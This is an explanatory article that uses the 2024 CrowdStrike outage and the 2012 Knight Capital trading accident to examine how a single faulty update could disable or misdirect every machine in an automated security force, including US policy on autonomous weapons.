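# Fleet-wide software update failures as precedents for automated security forces

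## How one software update can reach every machine in a force

A software update changes the program a machine runs. Makers of phones, cars and drones send updates over a network, often to every machine of a type within hours. They can repair a flaw this way without recalling the machines, but they can also spread a new flaw just as fast. In a fleet-wide update failure, a maker or operator accidentally sends out a faulty update and many machines malfunction at the same time.

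An automated security force consists of armed or policing machines that act largely without a human deciding each action. If every patrol robot in a city, or every armed drone in an army, received the same faulty update on the same night, the machines might stop. They might also carry on and do harm, and people would need some time to halt them. No fully automated security force exists, so nobody has seen this happen. The nearest evidence comes from accidents in other fleets, where a fleet is all the machines that run the same software under one operator or maker. Examples include office computers, trading systems, cars, and the partly automated equipment that soldiers and police already use. Deliberate attacks raise separate questions, although an attacker who seized the update system could reach the same machines.

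### The path of an update

A fleet's update channel is the route by which a maker or operator sends it new code, settings or models. Updates follow much the same order of events in a phone's channel as in a missile battery's, though the two channels look very different.

A developer changes something, such as a line of code, a speed limit, or the AI model that distinguishes people from lamp posts. A build system packs the change into a file. If the developer has made a mistake, it is now in one place, and correcting it may take minutes.

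Testers then run the package on simulators and usually on a few real machines. The mistakes they miss tend to appear only in conditions the test site lacks, such as an unusual mix of hardware or a crowd in heavy rain, or to come from a wrong assumption that the test shares with the code. Some errors nearly always get through. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a study for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre cites rates from a 2004 handbook. The industry average was 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and 0.1 to 0.5 in some cases where companies tested rigorously. NASA got the space shuttle's code down to zero errors, but that code had only about 500,000 lines. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million, and even the lowest of those rates would leave about 2,000 errors in it. Most leftover errors never hurt anyone, but nobody knows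 beforehand which ones will.

After testing, the maker signs the package cryptographically, using a secret key to compute a code from the file's contents. Each machine uses a matching public key to check that the file came from the maker and that nobody altered it on the way. This works well against forgery but doesn't detect faults in the software, so a faulty package with a valid signature will pass the check on every machine in the fleet.

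Distribution spreads an error in an update to every machine that receives it. The maker puts the signed file on a server, and the machines fetch it on a schedule or receive it at once. Sending an extra copy takes almost no work, so updating ten thousand machines need not take much longer than updating ten. The usual protection is a staged rollout, in which the maker sends the update to a few machines first and to the rest only if those work. A military unit that keeps its machines off the network and loads software by hand gets a crude version of this protection by accident, because updating them all can take days or weeks.

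Installation writes the new version to a machine's storage, and activation, which may come later, makes the machine run it. A machine may install an update overnight and start using it at the next restart, or keep a new function switched off until an operator wants it. A fault triggered by a date, or by an order that nobody has yet given, can therefore go unnoticed during a staged rollout, reach the whole fleet, and then appear everywhere at once. The remedy is rollback, which returns the machines to the previous version of their software. Rollback is quick if the old version is still stored on the machine and the machine can still receive commands. If the machine cannot start, somebody may have to go to it.

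### Shared causes and what the machines do next

A common-mode failure occurs when many units fail together from one shared cause. An average failure rate can hide this risk. Suppose each of 1,000 patrol robots has a 1 percent chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about ten robots break down each day, which a repair crew can handle. If every failure comes from one shared fault, all 1,000 robots fail together on one day in 100 and none fail on the other days. The average is ten a day in both cases. A commander who relies on that average and keeps twenty spares has enough for scattered breakdowns, but could replace only 2 percent of the force after a shared failure.

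Faulty code is the most obvious cause of failure across a fleet, but a faulty configuration update is easier to overlook. A configuration update changes what installed software does by giving it new data or settings, such as a list of stolen number plates or the map of a restricted area, without replacing its code. Because the code stays the same, people can easily treat the update as routine. In July 2024, a file of this type from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. A new AI model is hard to classify because it is a file of numbers that unchanged code can load, yet it can alter a machine's behaviour as much as a complete rewrite of the code would.

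In a shared-service failure, the whole fleet loses a network, signal or server that it depends on. To a bystander this may look exactly like a bad update, but the units received no faulty update, so rolling back their software would not fix it.

Each of these causes can produce a stop failure, in which the machine stops working, or a wrong-action failure, in which it keeps working but does the wrong thing. The cases below are hypothetical.

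| Shared cause | Stop failure | Wrong-action failure |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | Flight software crashes at start-up and no drone takes off | A revised tracking routine confuses two people, and robots follow the wrong one |
| Faulty configuration update | Robots cannot read a damaged settings file and shut down | A mistyped boundary turns a residential street into a restricted area |
| Shared-service failure | Machines lose the command network and halt where they are | Machines lose the network and continue with orders that headquarters has since cancelled |

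People usually notice a stop failure quickly, because nothing moves. A wrong-action failure can pass for normal work, especially if the operator sees only a screen that shows every unit as healthy. That tends to lengthen the exposure time, which runs from the first harmful effect of a fault until the machines stop causing harm. Designers can turn some wrong-action failures into stop failures by making a machine halt whenever its readings conflict. Whether halting is safer depends on the machine's job. A halted patrol robot is mostly a nuisance, but if an air-defence battery halts during an attack, the people it protects may die.

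### Scharre's aggregate damage potential

Scharre describes an autonomous weapon as one that would select and engage targets on its own. He assumes that it works properly under most conditions and asks how much damage it could do when it fails, before a human operator could take corrective action. He calls this amount the weapon's damage potential.

The damage an autonomous weapon could do depends partly on the hazard built into its task. A machine that drops 2,000-pound bombs is more dangerous than one with a taser, and a weapon that targets people puts civilians at greater risk than one that attacks only tanks or radars. The damage also depends on how fast the weapon fires and how long it takes someone to stop it. A robot that fires once every ten seconds for five minutes fires 30 shots, or 20 if it carries only 20 rounds. The weapon's range limits how many wrong targets it can reach. Scharre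 compares an intercontinental bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of ordnance with a quadcopter armed with a pistol. Both might be fully autonomous, but the bomber could do far more damage.

How quickly people can correct a weapon's mistakes depends mostly on how they control it. If it must wait for approval before each engagement, an attentive operator can halt it after the first mistake. If it proceeds unless a supervisor intervenes, the delay includes any communications lag plus the time the supervisor needs to notice the problem and decide what to do. If nobody can reach it during the mission, nobody can correct it until the mission ends. Scharre is sceptical of nominal supervision, and gives the example of an inattentive passenger expected to grab the wheel of a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic.

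The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly complained in an April 2026 policy paper that supervisors under time pressure drift into approving whatever the machine proposes. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for time-critical defence. If the pause applied to each engagement in turn, it would limit a single weapon to twelve engagements a minute, but it would not limit the number of weapons.

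Scharre argues that a software flaw in one weapon is likely to be present in every identical one, so planners should count the total damage that all weapons of that type operating at one time could do. The simplest way is to multiply the damage one weapon could do by the number in use. If a robot with 20 rounds could misdirect all of them because of one mistake, a fleet of 1,000 could misdirect 20,000. Scharre's own extreme case is mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons attack friendly forces.

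The multiplied figure is an upper limit, though, rather than a forecast. Machines with the same flaw fail together only if they all meet the condition that triggers it. A fault triggered by the clock may affect machines everywhere in the same second, but one triggered by snow will not affect units in the desert. Machines that are in storage or have not yet installed the update will also be unaffected. Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous weapons generally did not exist, so he was reasoning from the nature of copied software rather than from an observed disaster.

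### How much software present forces share

Even then, some weapons could select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person pulling the trigger for every shot. ARI lists the Phalanx gun that defends ships at close range, the Navy's Aegis combat system, the Army's Patriot air-defence system and loitering munitions of the Harpy class, which wait over an area for a target. Aegis and Patriot run on fixed rules that engineers can trace. Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for finding objects of interest in drone footage and other surveillance data, suggests possible targets, but humans decide what to do with them. Today's forces are human organisations with automated parts, and their exposure to a shared fault depends on how many of those parts run the same software.

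The management of those parts is becoming more centralised in the United States. Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems in July 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that on November 30 officials set October 1, 2027 as the date for a new command to reach initial capability. The command is to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. That headquarters could still buy from twenty makers with twenty sets of code, but it would be in a better position than the separate services to impose a common standard, and with it a common update channel.

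Weapons can also share the software that tells them what to attack. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, argues for treating that software as a weapon system itself, because it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. On this view, a fleet of drones from many makers could still have a single point of failure, since one bad update to the targeting program would misdirect all of them without changing any code on the drones. In Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), the defence analyst Branko Ruzic similarly argues that an error in an AI model would recur at every node running that model. He wants commanders to be authorised in advance to shut such a system down in the field and go back to manual methods. His article is an opinion piece built around an imagined near miss, so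 it shows how the failure could happen but not how likely it is.

Police departments that buy commercial drones or robots commonly depend on the manufacturer for software, and the manufacturer may supply the same version to many departments. In that case, no single police chief controls the fleet, because a single update can reach every machine the manufacturer has sold.

The pace of updates also matters. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued an AI strategy on January 9 (Department of War, 2026). In it, Hegseth ordered officials to arrange with AI vendors for the latest models to be ready for use within 30 days of their public release. He wanted rapid model updates "across all echelons" and made the 30-day target a primary criterion for buying models. Although the order covers AI models in general, including those used for office work, it leaves about a month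 for everything between a vendor's release and military use. Hegseth openly accepted the tradeoff, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and he created a monthly board with authority to waive requirements not set by statute.

AI tools may also soon increase the number of updates. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reported new guidance on writing military software with AI, effective September 8. If the tools speed up the work as intended, more updates will go out each year, and each could introduce the same fault in every machine.

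Some current policy could reduce this risk. Hegseth's strategy calls for modular designs, which let a program office replace one component without the main contractor's help. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump criticised dependence on single vendors and told agencies to bring in models from several. Forces that ran different models side by side would be less likely to fail all at once. But the memorandum also asks agencies to share AI technologies across missions where possible, which would spread any one model more widely. Trump also ordered that no company should be able to materially modify an AI system on which troops depend without the government's knowledge and approval. This bars vendors from making such changes secretly, but it offers less protection against a faulty update that an official has reviewed and approved.

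### What Directive 3000.09 requires after a change

The main American policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It binds only the Defense Department, so it doesn't cover police forces. After a weapon's initial operational test, any further change to the system must undergo appropriate verification and testing to make sure its critical safety features still work. Testers must identify any new operating states the change introduces. If the change affects how the weapon moves between states, the whole system may need a new operational test.

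"Any further changes" is broad wording. It seems to cover a new settings file or AI model as well as new code, though the testing rule mentions neither settings files nor AI models. The word "appropriate" gives officials considerable discretion over how much testing to do.

Many autonomous weapons must also pass a separate review, in which three senior officials approve them before formal development and again before fielding. Some types are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden attack. After a modification, an approved weapon needs another senior review only if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. A routine update would not normally meet that test. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of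 urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the retesting rule.

These provisions address whether a change is safe, but not how many weapons may receive it at once. The directive has no rule on staged rollout or on keeping the previous version ready for rollback, though individual weapons programmes may set such rules. Its closest provision is that, before a weapon is fielded, testing must have shown that people can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. That requires a fast update channel, which would deliver a faulty correction just as quickly.

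The directive's text may already be out of date. In his memorandum of June 5, 2026, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask what safeguards would apply if the revision sped up fielding or compressed testing. The update was still pending on July 24, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared. The deadline passed on September 3, and public reporting does not make clear whether the Pentagon met it.

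## The CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024

At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike published a new settings file for Windows computers running its Falcon software, then withdrew it 78 minutes later. The file crashed about 8.5 million computers, and many of them crashed again when they restarted.

The public record of this accident is unusually detailed. CrowdStrike published its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) five days after the crash and its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) on August 6. The company could expect lawsuits, which is a reason to read both with some caution. But in them the company admits a series of missed checks, and the technical part extends a crash analysis that Microsoft had already published.

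### Why Falcon runs in the kernel and why its data changes so often

Falcon puts a program called a sensor on each of a customer's computers. The sensor monitors the machine's activity, such as which programs start and which files they change, and compares it with patterns typical of attackers. Depending on the customer's settings, the sensor observes the activity, raises an alert or blocks the activity. In its report for the quarter ending April 30, 2026, CrowdStrike lists banks and other financial firms, health care, manufacturers, retailers, schools and all levels of American government among its markets.

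Part of the sensor runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, which manages memory and hardware for every other program. According to CrowdStrike, this lets the sensor monitor activity across the whole system, stop a malicious file before Windows writes it to disk, and load early enough in start-up to catch malware that launches before ordinary programs do.

The drawback is that kernel errors are much more serious. If a word processor tries to read memory that doesn't exist, Windows closes only that program, but if a kernel component does the same, Windows halts the entire machine and shows the blue error screen.

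CrowdStrike updates the sensor in two ways. The first is a sensor release, which contains program code. The company tests each release, runs it on its own computers and gives it to early adopters before offering it to everyone. Microsoft's hardware certification programme also tests it. The second is what CrowdStrike calls Rapid Response Content, which consists of patterns for the existing code to look for. CrowdStrike can send this content directly from its servers as a configuration update, because attackers change their methods too often for the company to keep up by rewriting and recertifying kernel code each time.

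Falcon's AI models go out by the slower route, inside sensor releases. The file that caused the outage contained hand-written rules.

### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

The fault dates to February 28, 2024, when CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the sensor. This version included a new template for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another.

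A template is like a blank form. CrowdStrike's analysts fill in its fields with the signs of a particular attack, and the sensor compares each field with what is happening on the computer. CrowdStrike sends the completed templates to customers in a numbered file, in this case Channel File 291. The new template defined 21 fields, but the code that collected information from the computer supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

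For almost five months this mismatch had no effect. An analyst who doesn't need to check a field can fill it with a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor doesn't need to look up the corresponding value. CrowdStrike sent out one completed form on March 5 and three more between April 8 and April 24. All four had a wildcard in the 21st field, so they worked.

On July 19 the company sent out two more, and one of them had a specific criterion in the 21st field. The next time Windows notified the sensor of this kind of activity, the following happened:

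1. The sensor went to fetch the 21st value from a list of 20. Each place in the list held the memory address of a piece of text, so the sensor read whatever happened to lie just past the end of the list.
2. The code checked whether that place was empty. It contained leftover data, so the check passed.
3. The sensor treated the leftover data as an address and tried to read from it. No valid memory existed there.
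4. Windows halted the machine.

The crashes began with what programmers call an out-of-bounds read. CrowdStrike had designed the component that reads its update files to recover from bad content, but Windows does not let a kernel program recover from this error.

The faulty code had been on customers' machines for up to 142 days before July 19, when a new file became the first to make the sensor run it in a harmful way. No code changed that day, and CrowdStrike insists that the file was configuration data, though people often describe the event as a bad software or driver update. *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) still calls it a driver update. The distinction between code and configuration data helps explain the accident because the company reserved its most careful release process for code.

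### Why every check passed

CrowdStrike did test its software. The fault got past at least six checks, listed here in rough order.

| Check | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| Compiling the sensor's code | The build tools did not compare the number of fields with the number of values |
| Twelve automated test cases for the template | Engineers had put a wildcard in the 21st field every time |
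| Windows certification of sensor releases | The tests used the channel files of the day, before the July file existed |
| Stress test on March 5 | The test form matched any possible value |
| Four live deployments in March and April | All four forms had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Content Validator on July 19 | Its rules expected the sensor to supply 21 values |

The Content Validator is a program that checks each new file before publication. It compared the July file with the template's definition, which had 21 fields, and found nothing wrong. But the definition was at least part of the mistake, so a file could match it and still crash the sensor.

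CrowdStrike gives three reasons for publishing the file on July 19: the March stress test, its trust in the validator, and the success of the earlier deployments. None of these was good evidence about this file, because the stress test and the deployments had never exercised the 21st field and the validator had the same wrong number built into it. CrowdStrike did not test the July file on a few real Windows machines. It had run that sort of test on the first form made from the template but did not require one for each later form. The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering* also faulted the company for relying on a validator instead of tests on the machines themselves.

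Common-mode failure can affect a fleet's safeguards as well as its machines. The six checks were not independent. The test cases, the stress test and the live deployments all missed the fault because of how people had filled in one field, so a fourth test of the same kind would have missed it too. If all six checks had been independent and each had missed one fault in ten, only one fault in a million would have got past them all.

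Checking that the list had 21 items before reading the 21st would have prevented the crash, even if every other failure had still occurred. This is an ordinary programming precaution, and CrowdStrike added it on July 25.

### Why the file went to everyone at once

CrowdStrike used a staged rollout for sensor releases, but not for Rapid Response Content, which it describes as designed to respond to changing threats "at operational speed". In a staged rollout, customers in the last stage remain exposed to new techniques that criminals are already using until the update reaches them.

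That is a real drawback, but it doesn't seem to have applied here. The July 19 file was meant to gather data about possible new attack techniques, not to defend against an attack in progress, so a delay of a few hours would probably have done customers very little harm.

A staged rollout would also have worked well against this fault, because the crash was obvious and did not depend on a rare date or an unusual mix of hardware. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 percent of the affected computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and the company could have stopped the rollout before it understood the bug.

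Customers could not easily have protected themselves, because Falcon let them delay new sensor releases but not Rapid Response Content. They could choose whether each part of their fleet ran the newest sensor release or one of the two before it, and many cautious IT departments use such settings to let others find problems first. A company that kept every computer two releases behind would still have received the July file along with everyone else, and the file would have crashed any machine running sensor version 7.11 or later. After the outage, CrowdStrike promised to let customers choose when and where to install Rapid Response Content.

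### Seventy-eight minutes to spread, days to repair

The file affected Windows computers that were running version 7.11 or later of CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor and were online between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC. Macs and Linux machines were not affected. If all 8.5 million computers received the file in that window, it reached an average of about 109,000 a minute. The window opened just after midnight on the American east coast, when many office computers were probably off, so the same mistake at noon might have done more damage there.

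At 05:27 CrowdStrike reverted the change on its servers. Computers that connected after that were safe, but those that had already crashed still had the bad file, because the sensor saves channel files to disk. When a crashed machine restarted, its sensor loaded early, read the bad file and could crash the machine again before it could download the corrected one.

CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) credits customers and partners with bringing many computers back within hours. But when a machine could not start properly, somebody generally had to remove the file by hand. That takes a few minutes on one laptop, but is a much bigger job for a company with tens of thousands of computers spread over check-in desks, warehouses and home offices.

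CrowdStrike reported that by the evening of July 29, ten days after the outage, the number of its Windows sensors online was about 99 percent of what it had been before the update. The company said this number normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so this was close to a full recovery. But the figure includes sensors on computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers back in service could have been lower.

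### Delta's slow recovery

The same fault affected some airlines much more than others. Delta Air Lines was by far the hardest hit in the United States, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights, and the disruption lasted well into the following week.

The parties disagree about why Delta took so long to recover. Fortune's *Delta CrowdStrike clash over 500 million IT outage blame* (2024) reported that Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said the airline depended more on Windows than its competitors did and complained that CrowdStrike had offered only free consulting advice. CrowdStrike said its chief executive had personally contacted Bastian and received no reply. CrowdStrike and Microsoft have blamed the long recovery on Delta's outdated technology and its refusal of help.

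The US Department of Transportation opened an inquiry into why Delta took longer than other airlines to recover. It also looked into complaints about customer service, including reports of children stranded at airports without their parents. iTnews reported in June 2026 that the government had closed the inquiry.

These explanations are compatible. CrowdStrike caused the crashes, but how long each operator's disruption lasted also depended on factors such as how many of its important systems ran Windows and how quickly its staff could repair them. Two police forces with the same robots and the same faulty update could likewise take very different amounts of time to recover.

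### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike made technical repairs quickly. On the day of the outage, it wrote a patch for its build tools to catch any mismatch between fields and values, and it began using the patch on July 27. It corrected the sensor to supply all 21 values and scheduled this fix and the new check on the list's length for general release by August 9. It also allowed only a wildcard in the 21st field, which protected customers who had not yet installed the corrected sensor.

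CrowdStrike's changes to its procedures probably matter more than its fix for this fault, since the next fault will be different. The company now tests every new form before release, not just the first from each template. New content goes to a small test group first and then to successively larger groups, with a pause at each step to collect data from the machines. If problems appear, the company can roll the content back. It also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code and began an independent review of its whole process from development to deployment.

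Other companies' security products also run in the Windows kernel, so Microsoft's problem extended beyond CrowdStrike. In September 2024, Microsoft brought those companies together to discuss safer rollouts (*Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers*, 2024). Two months later, it announced in *Windows security and resiliency* (2024) that members of its security partner programme would have to update their products gradually and monitor the results.

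In the same announcement, Microsoft introduced Quick Machine Recovery, which lets administrators remotely send repairs to Windows computers that cannot start. Visiting such machines in person was the slowest part of the July 2024 recovery. The feature is off by default on the business editions of Windows 11, so it will not help an organisation in the next outage unless an administrator has enabled it. It is also another update channel with access to every machine, so Microsoft will have to test the repairs as carefully as any other update.

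Moving security software out of the kernel has taken longer. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) promised selected partners a private preview of the tools for this in July 2025. The finished version, the Windows endpoint security platform, became generally available on Windows 11 on November 17, 2026, almost 28 months after the outage. It lets security products run as ordinary programs while they monitor files, other programs and system settings, and block suspicious activity. A memory error like the one in July 2024 would then normally crash the security product but not the computer.

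Microsoft's *What's next* lists eight products that will adopt the platform, with Falcon due in the first quarter of 2027. CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu says the platform will "augment" Falcon's kernel-level protection, and Cimpanu reports that the new products will still use kernel drivers, but far less. Since some malware starts before ordinary programs do, security companies will probably want to keep some code in the kernel for as long as Microsoft allows it.

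### Who has paid

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024 for gross negligence, breach of contract and computer trespass. It alleges more than $500 million in lost revenue and response costs, according to SecurityWeek. It accuses CrowdStrike of installing the update without Delta's knowledge or consent and without a staged rollout. In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let much of the case proceed, including the gross negligence claim (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). The two sides were still exchanging evidence when CrowdStrike filed its report for the quarter ending April 30, 2026.

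If Delta wins its case on gross negligence, other software makers would have a strong legal reason never to send an untried file to every customer at once. If it loses or settles, whether doing so is gross negligence will remain an open question.

CrowdStrike has done well in the other lawsuits. A federal judge dismissed a suit by airline passengers in June 2025, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. A suit by investors ended in January 2026. There are also disputes between companies that had no part in the accident and their customers or insurers. *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that United is suing one of its insurers for refusing to pay a $5 million share of its losses, although seven others had paid theirs. *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026) reports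 that in January 2026 a federal judge allowed Delta customers to pursue some previously dismissed claims about their disrupted travel.

The incident cost CrowdStrike about $178 million after insurance in the two financial years to January 2026, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, and another $18 million in the following quarter. The $196 million total, which covers legal, professional and related expenses, is less than 40 percent of what Delta alone says it lost.

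Customers as a group did not leave CrowdStrike either. Its deferred revenue, which is money billed for service not yet provided, rose from $3.7 billion at the end of January 2025 to $4.7 billion at the end of April 2026. Replacing security software across a large organisation is slow and risky, and a competitor's product may also run in the kernel, so it could pose the same risk. An army that had built its operations around one maker's drones might find it even harder to switch after a bad update.

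### How far a security force resembles Falcon

CrowdStrike's Falcon is closer to an automated security force than most office software is. Customers give it unusual powers over their machines because it has to stop attackers before they can act. They let it block activity without asking a person each time, and they accept rapid updates from CrowdStrike because attackers keep adapting.

An army would have much the same reasons to rush an update. If an enemy repainted its vehicles or found a way to jam a sensor, commanders would want new recognition data on every drone within hours. Officials might then release that data with as little checking as CrowdStrike gave Channel File 291. Hegseth's 30-day target for new AI models reflects a similar preference for speed.

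Repair could be harder for an army than it was for Delta. A technician can walk to a check-in desk, but a disabled drone may be lying in a field within range of enemy guns. A ground robot that cannot restart may also block the only road that technicians could use to reach it.

The resemblance has an important limit, because the 8.5 million computers stopped working and did not act against anyone. The crash was also obvious, which helps explain how CrowdStrike could withdraw the file after 78 minutes. Faulty security software can also keep running and treat harmless files or people as threats. An armed robot with that fault would go on using the bad data after its maker had withdrawn the file, until somebody corrected it or switched it off.

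## The trading software that cost Knight Capital $460 million in 45 minutes

When the American stock market opened at 9:30 on August 1, 2012, software at the brokerage Knight Capital began buying and selling far more shares than customers had ordered. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop it and lost more than $460 million. Unlike the CrowdStrike crash, this was a wrong-action failure, because the software kept trading at full speed.

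Knight, based in Jersey City, New Jersey, handled about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed shares. The most detailed official account of its accident is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. The order settled the SEC's case against Knight, which neither admitted nor denied the findings, so no court tested them.

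### Power Peg and the counter that moved

A broker often splits a customer's order into smaller ones, because a single large order can push the price against the customer. The original is called the parent order and the smaller ones are called child orders. At Knight, a program named SMARS split parent orders and sent the child orders to exchanges.

Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares and the program sends child orders for 100 shares each. Some part of the software has to count the shares bought and stop the program at 1,000. Without that count, the program will keep sending child orders after the tenth.

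SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, which had a counter of this kind. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where it could still run. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg could send child orders but could not detect when the parent order was complete. The fault went untriggered for seven years, compared with less than five months for the CrowdStrike fault.

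In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was preparing a new trading program for orders from individual investors. The SEC approved it on July 3, and it was due to open 29 days later, on August 1. That interval was about as long as Hegseth's 30-day target for new AI models, though the SEC did not blame Knight's mistake on haste, and Knight may have started work before July. *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) reported that the exchange also issued three other changes to its trading rules on August 1.

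Knight meant its new code for the exchange's program to replace Power Peg. The programmers reused a flag from the old code, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order. On a server running the new code, "yes" sent the order to the exchange's new program, but on a server still running the old code, it switched on Power Peg.

### Seven correct servers and one old one

SMARS ran on eight servers. Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few at a time over several days. A technician failed to copy it to one server. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed that the eighth server still had Power Peg.

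Knight's chief executive, Tom Joyce, blamed a "large software bug" for triggering "dormant" code, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. His explanation was closer to what happened than the common one, which often blames bad new software. Knight encouraged the common explanation the day after the accident, in a statement published in Finextra's *Knight Capital blames tech glitch for stock market chaos*. The firm blamed its "installation of trading software" and said it had since removed the software. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) similarly describes a new trading system that failed as soon as Knight deployed it, and dates the accident to July 31.

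The SEC found that the seven servers with the new code processed their orders correctly on August 1, and that the problem began on the one server the update had missed. Knight then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the other seven.

| Time | Seven servers | Eighth server | Effect of an order with the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 27 | Old code | Old code | Knight was no longer using the flag |
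| Market opening, August 1 | New code | Old code | Correct on seven servers, endless child orders on the eighth |
| After the attempted repair | Old code | Old code | Endless child orders on any of the eight |

Knight's installation of the code over several days did not expose the old code on the eighth server, although it resembled a staged rollout. The flag came into use only when the exchange's program opened on August 1, and until then the eighth server showed no visible difference from the others.

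Knight could not safely have tested the flag earlier, either. On July 27 only some servers had the new code, so a live order with the flag could have started Power Peg on any server still waiting for the update. Because the programmers had reused Power Peg's flag, it was dangerous until every server had the new code, and Knight had no check to confirm that they all did. With a new flag, the server still running the old code would probably have ignored or rejected the order.

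A staged rollout also directs engineers' attention to the machines that have received the update. At Knight, those machines worked, and the failure came from a machine that nobody was watching because nobody knew it had missed the update.

### Four million trades from 212 orders

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the main market opened, when an internal system at Knight began sending automated e-mails in response to customers' orders for the early session. The e-mails mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30 the system had sent 97 of them to a group of employees. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. Anyone who had read one and recognised the name would have had a strong clue, because Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier.

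Once the market opened, orders with the flag reached the eighth server, which began sending child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

Power Peg processed 212 customer orders that morning. From these, SMARS sent millions of child orders, which led to more than 4 million executions, or completed trades, in 154 stocks. Over 45 minutes, that is roughly 1,500 executions a second, and about 19,000 for each customer order. The executions involved 397 million shares, or about 100 each, so a single trade would not have looked strange and the fault was visible only in the total.

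By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more stock in 80 companies than it had sold. In 74 others, it had a net short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them later. The trades also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

Knight then had to get rid of these positions. The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) reports that Knight's buying had driven up many stocks, and that the losses seem to have come when it sold them back at lower prices. The exchange offered little relief, canceling trades in only six of the 148 stocks in which it found irregular trading. Prices in those six had moved at least 30 percent from the opening, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel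 some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012).

Knight first put the loss at $440 million and later at $457.6 million. Its share price fell 32 percent on the day of the accident and another 63 percent the next day. The firm avoided bankruptcy with $400 million in new cash, according to Arnold & Porter's *SEC Makes Cybersecurity Mandatory for Securities Exchanges* (2014), though some accounts, including Scharre's book, describe it as bankrupt. Knight merged with Getco, a Chicago company, the year after the accident.

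### How the rollback spread the fault

Knight's technicians searched for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers went back to the old code, which included Power Peg, while customers' orders kept arriving with the flag set to "yes". The seven servers then began to fail in the same way as the eighth.

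This was an understandable mistake. Trading had gone wrong as soon as the new software went into use that morning, so removing it was an obvious thing to try. A rollback the day before would have done no harm, because nobody was yet sending orders with the flag.

By August 1 the old software was receiving orders that it could no longer handle safely. Customers and the exchange had already moved to the new program, and rolling back Knight's servers did not change that. Knight needed to block orders with the flag before rolling back the seven servers. That would have kept the fault from spreading, though the eighth server might have kept trading for the orders it already had. The SEC did not publish the time of the rollback, so the loss it added cannot be determined from the SEC's order.

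### Mixed versions in other systems

Engineers elsewhere often have trouble when two versions of a program run side by side. In *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) examined 123 failures in eight widely used programs that spread data or work over many computers. They counted only failures that need an upgrade to occur, not ordinary bugs in the new version. About two thirds arose because the old and new versions made incompatible assumptions about the same information. That information was in stored files in 60 percent of those cases and in network messages in 40 percent.

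Developers caught only 37 percent of these faults before release, and the rest appeared in use. The standard test framework runs one version at a time, so it cannot expose a conflict between two. The remedy may take little extra work, though. More than 70 percent of the failures would have appeared if developers had run their existing tests while upgrading between the right pair of versions, and in over 80 percent of cases two consecutive versions were enough.

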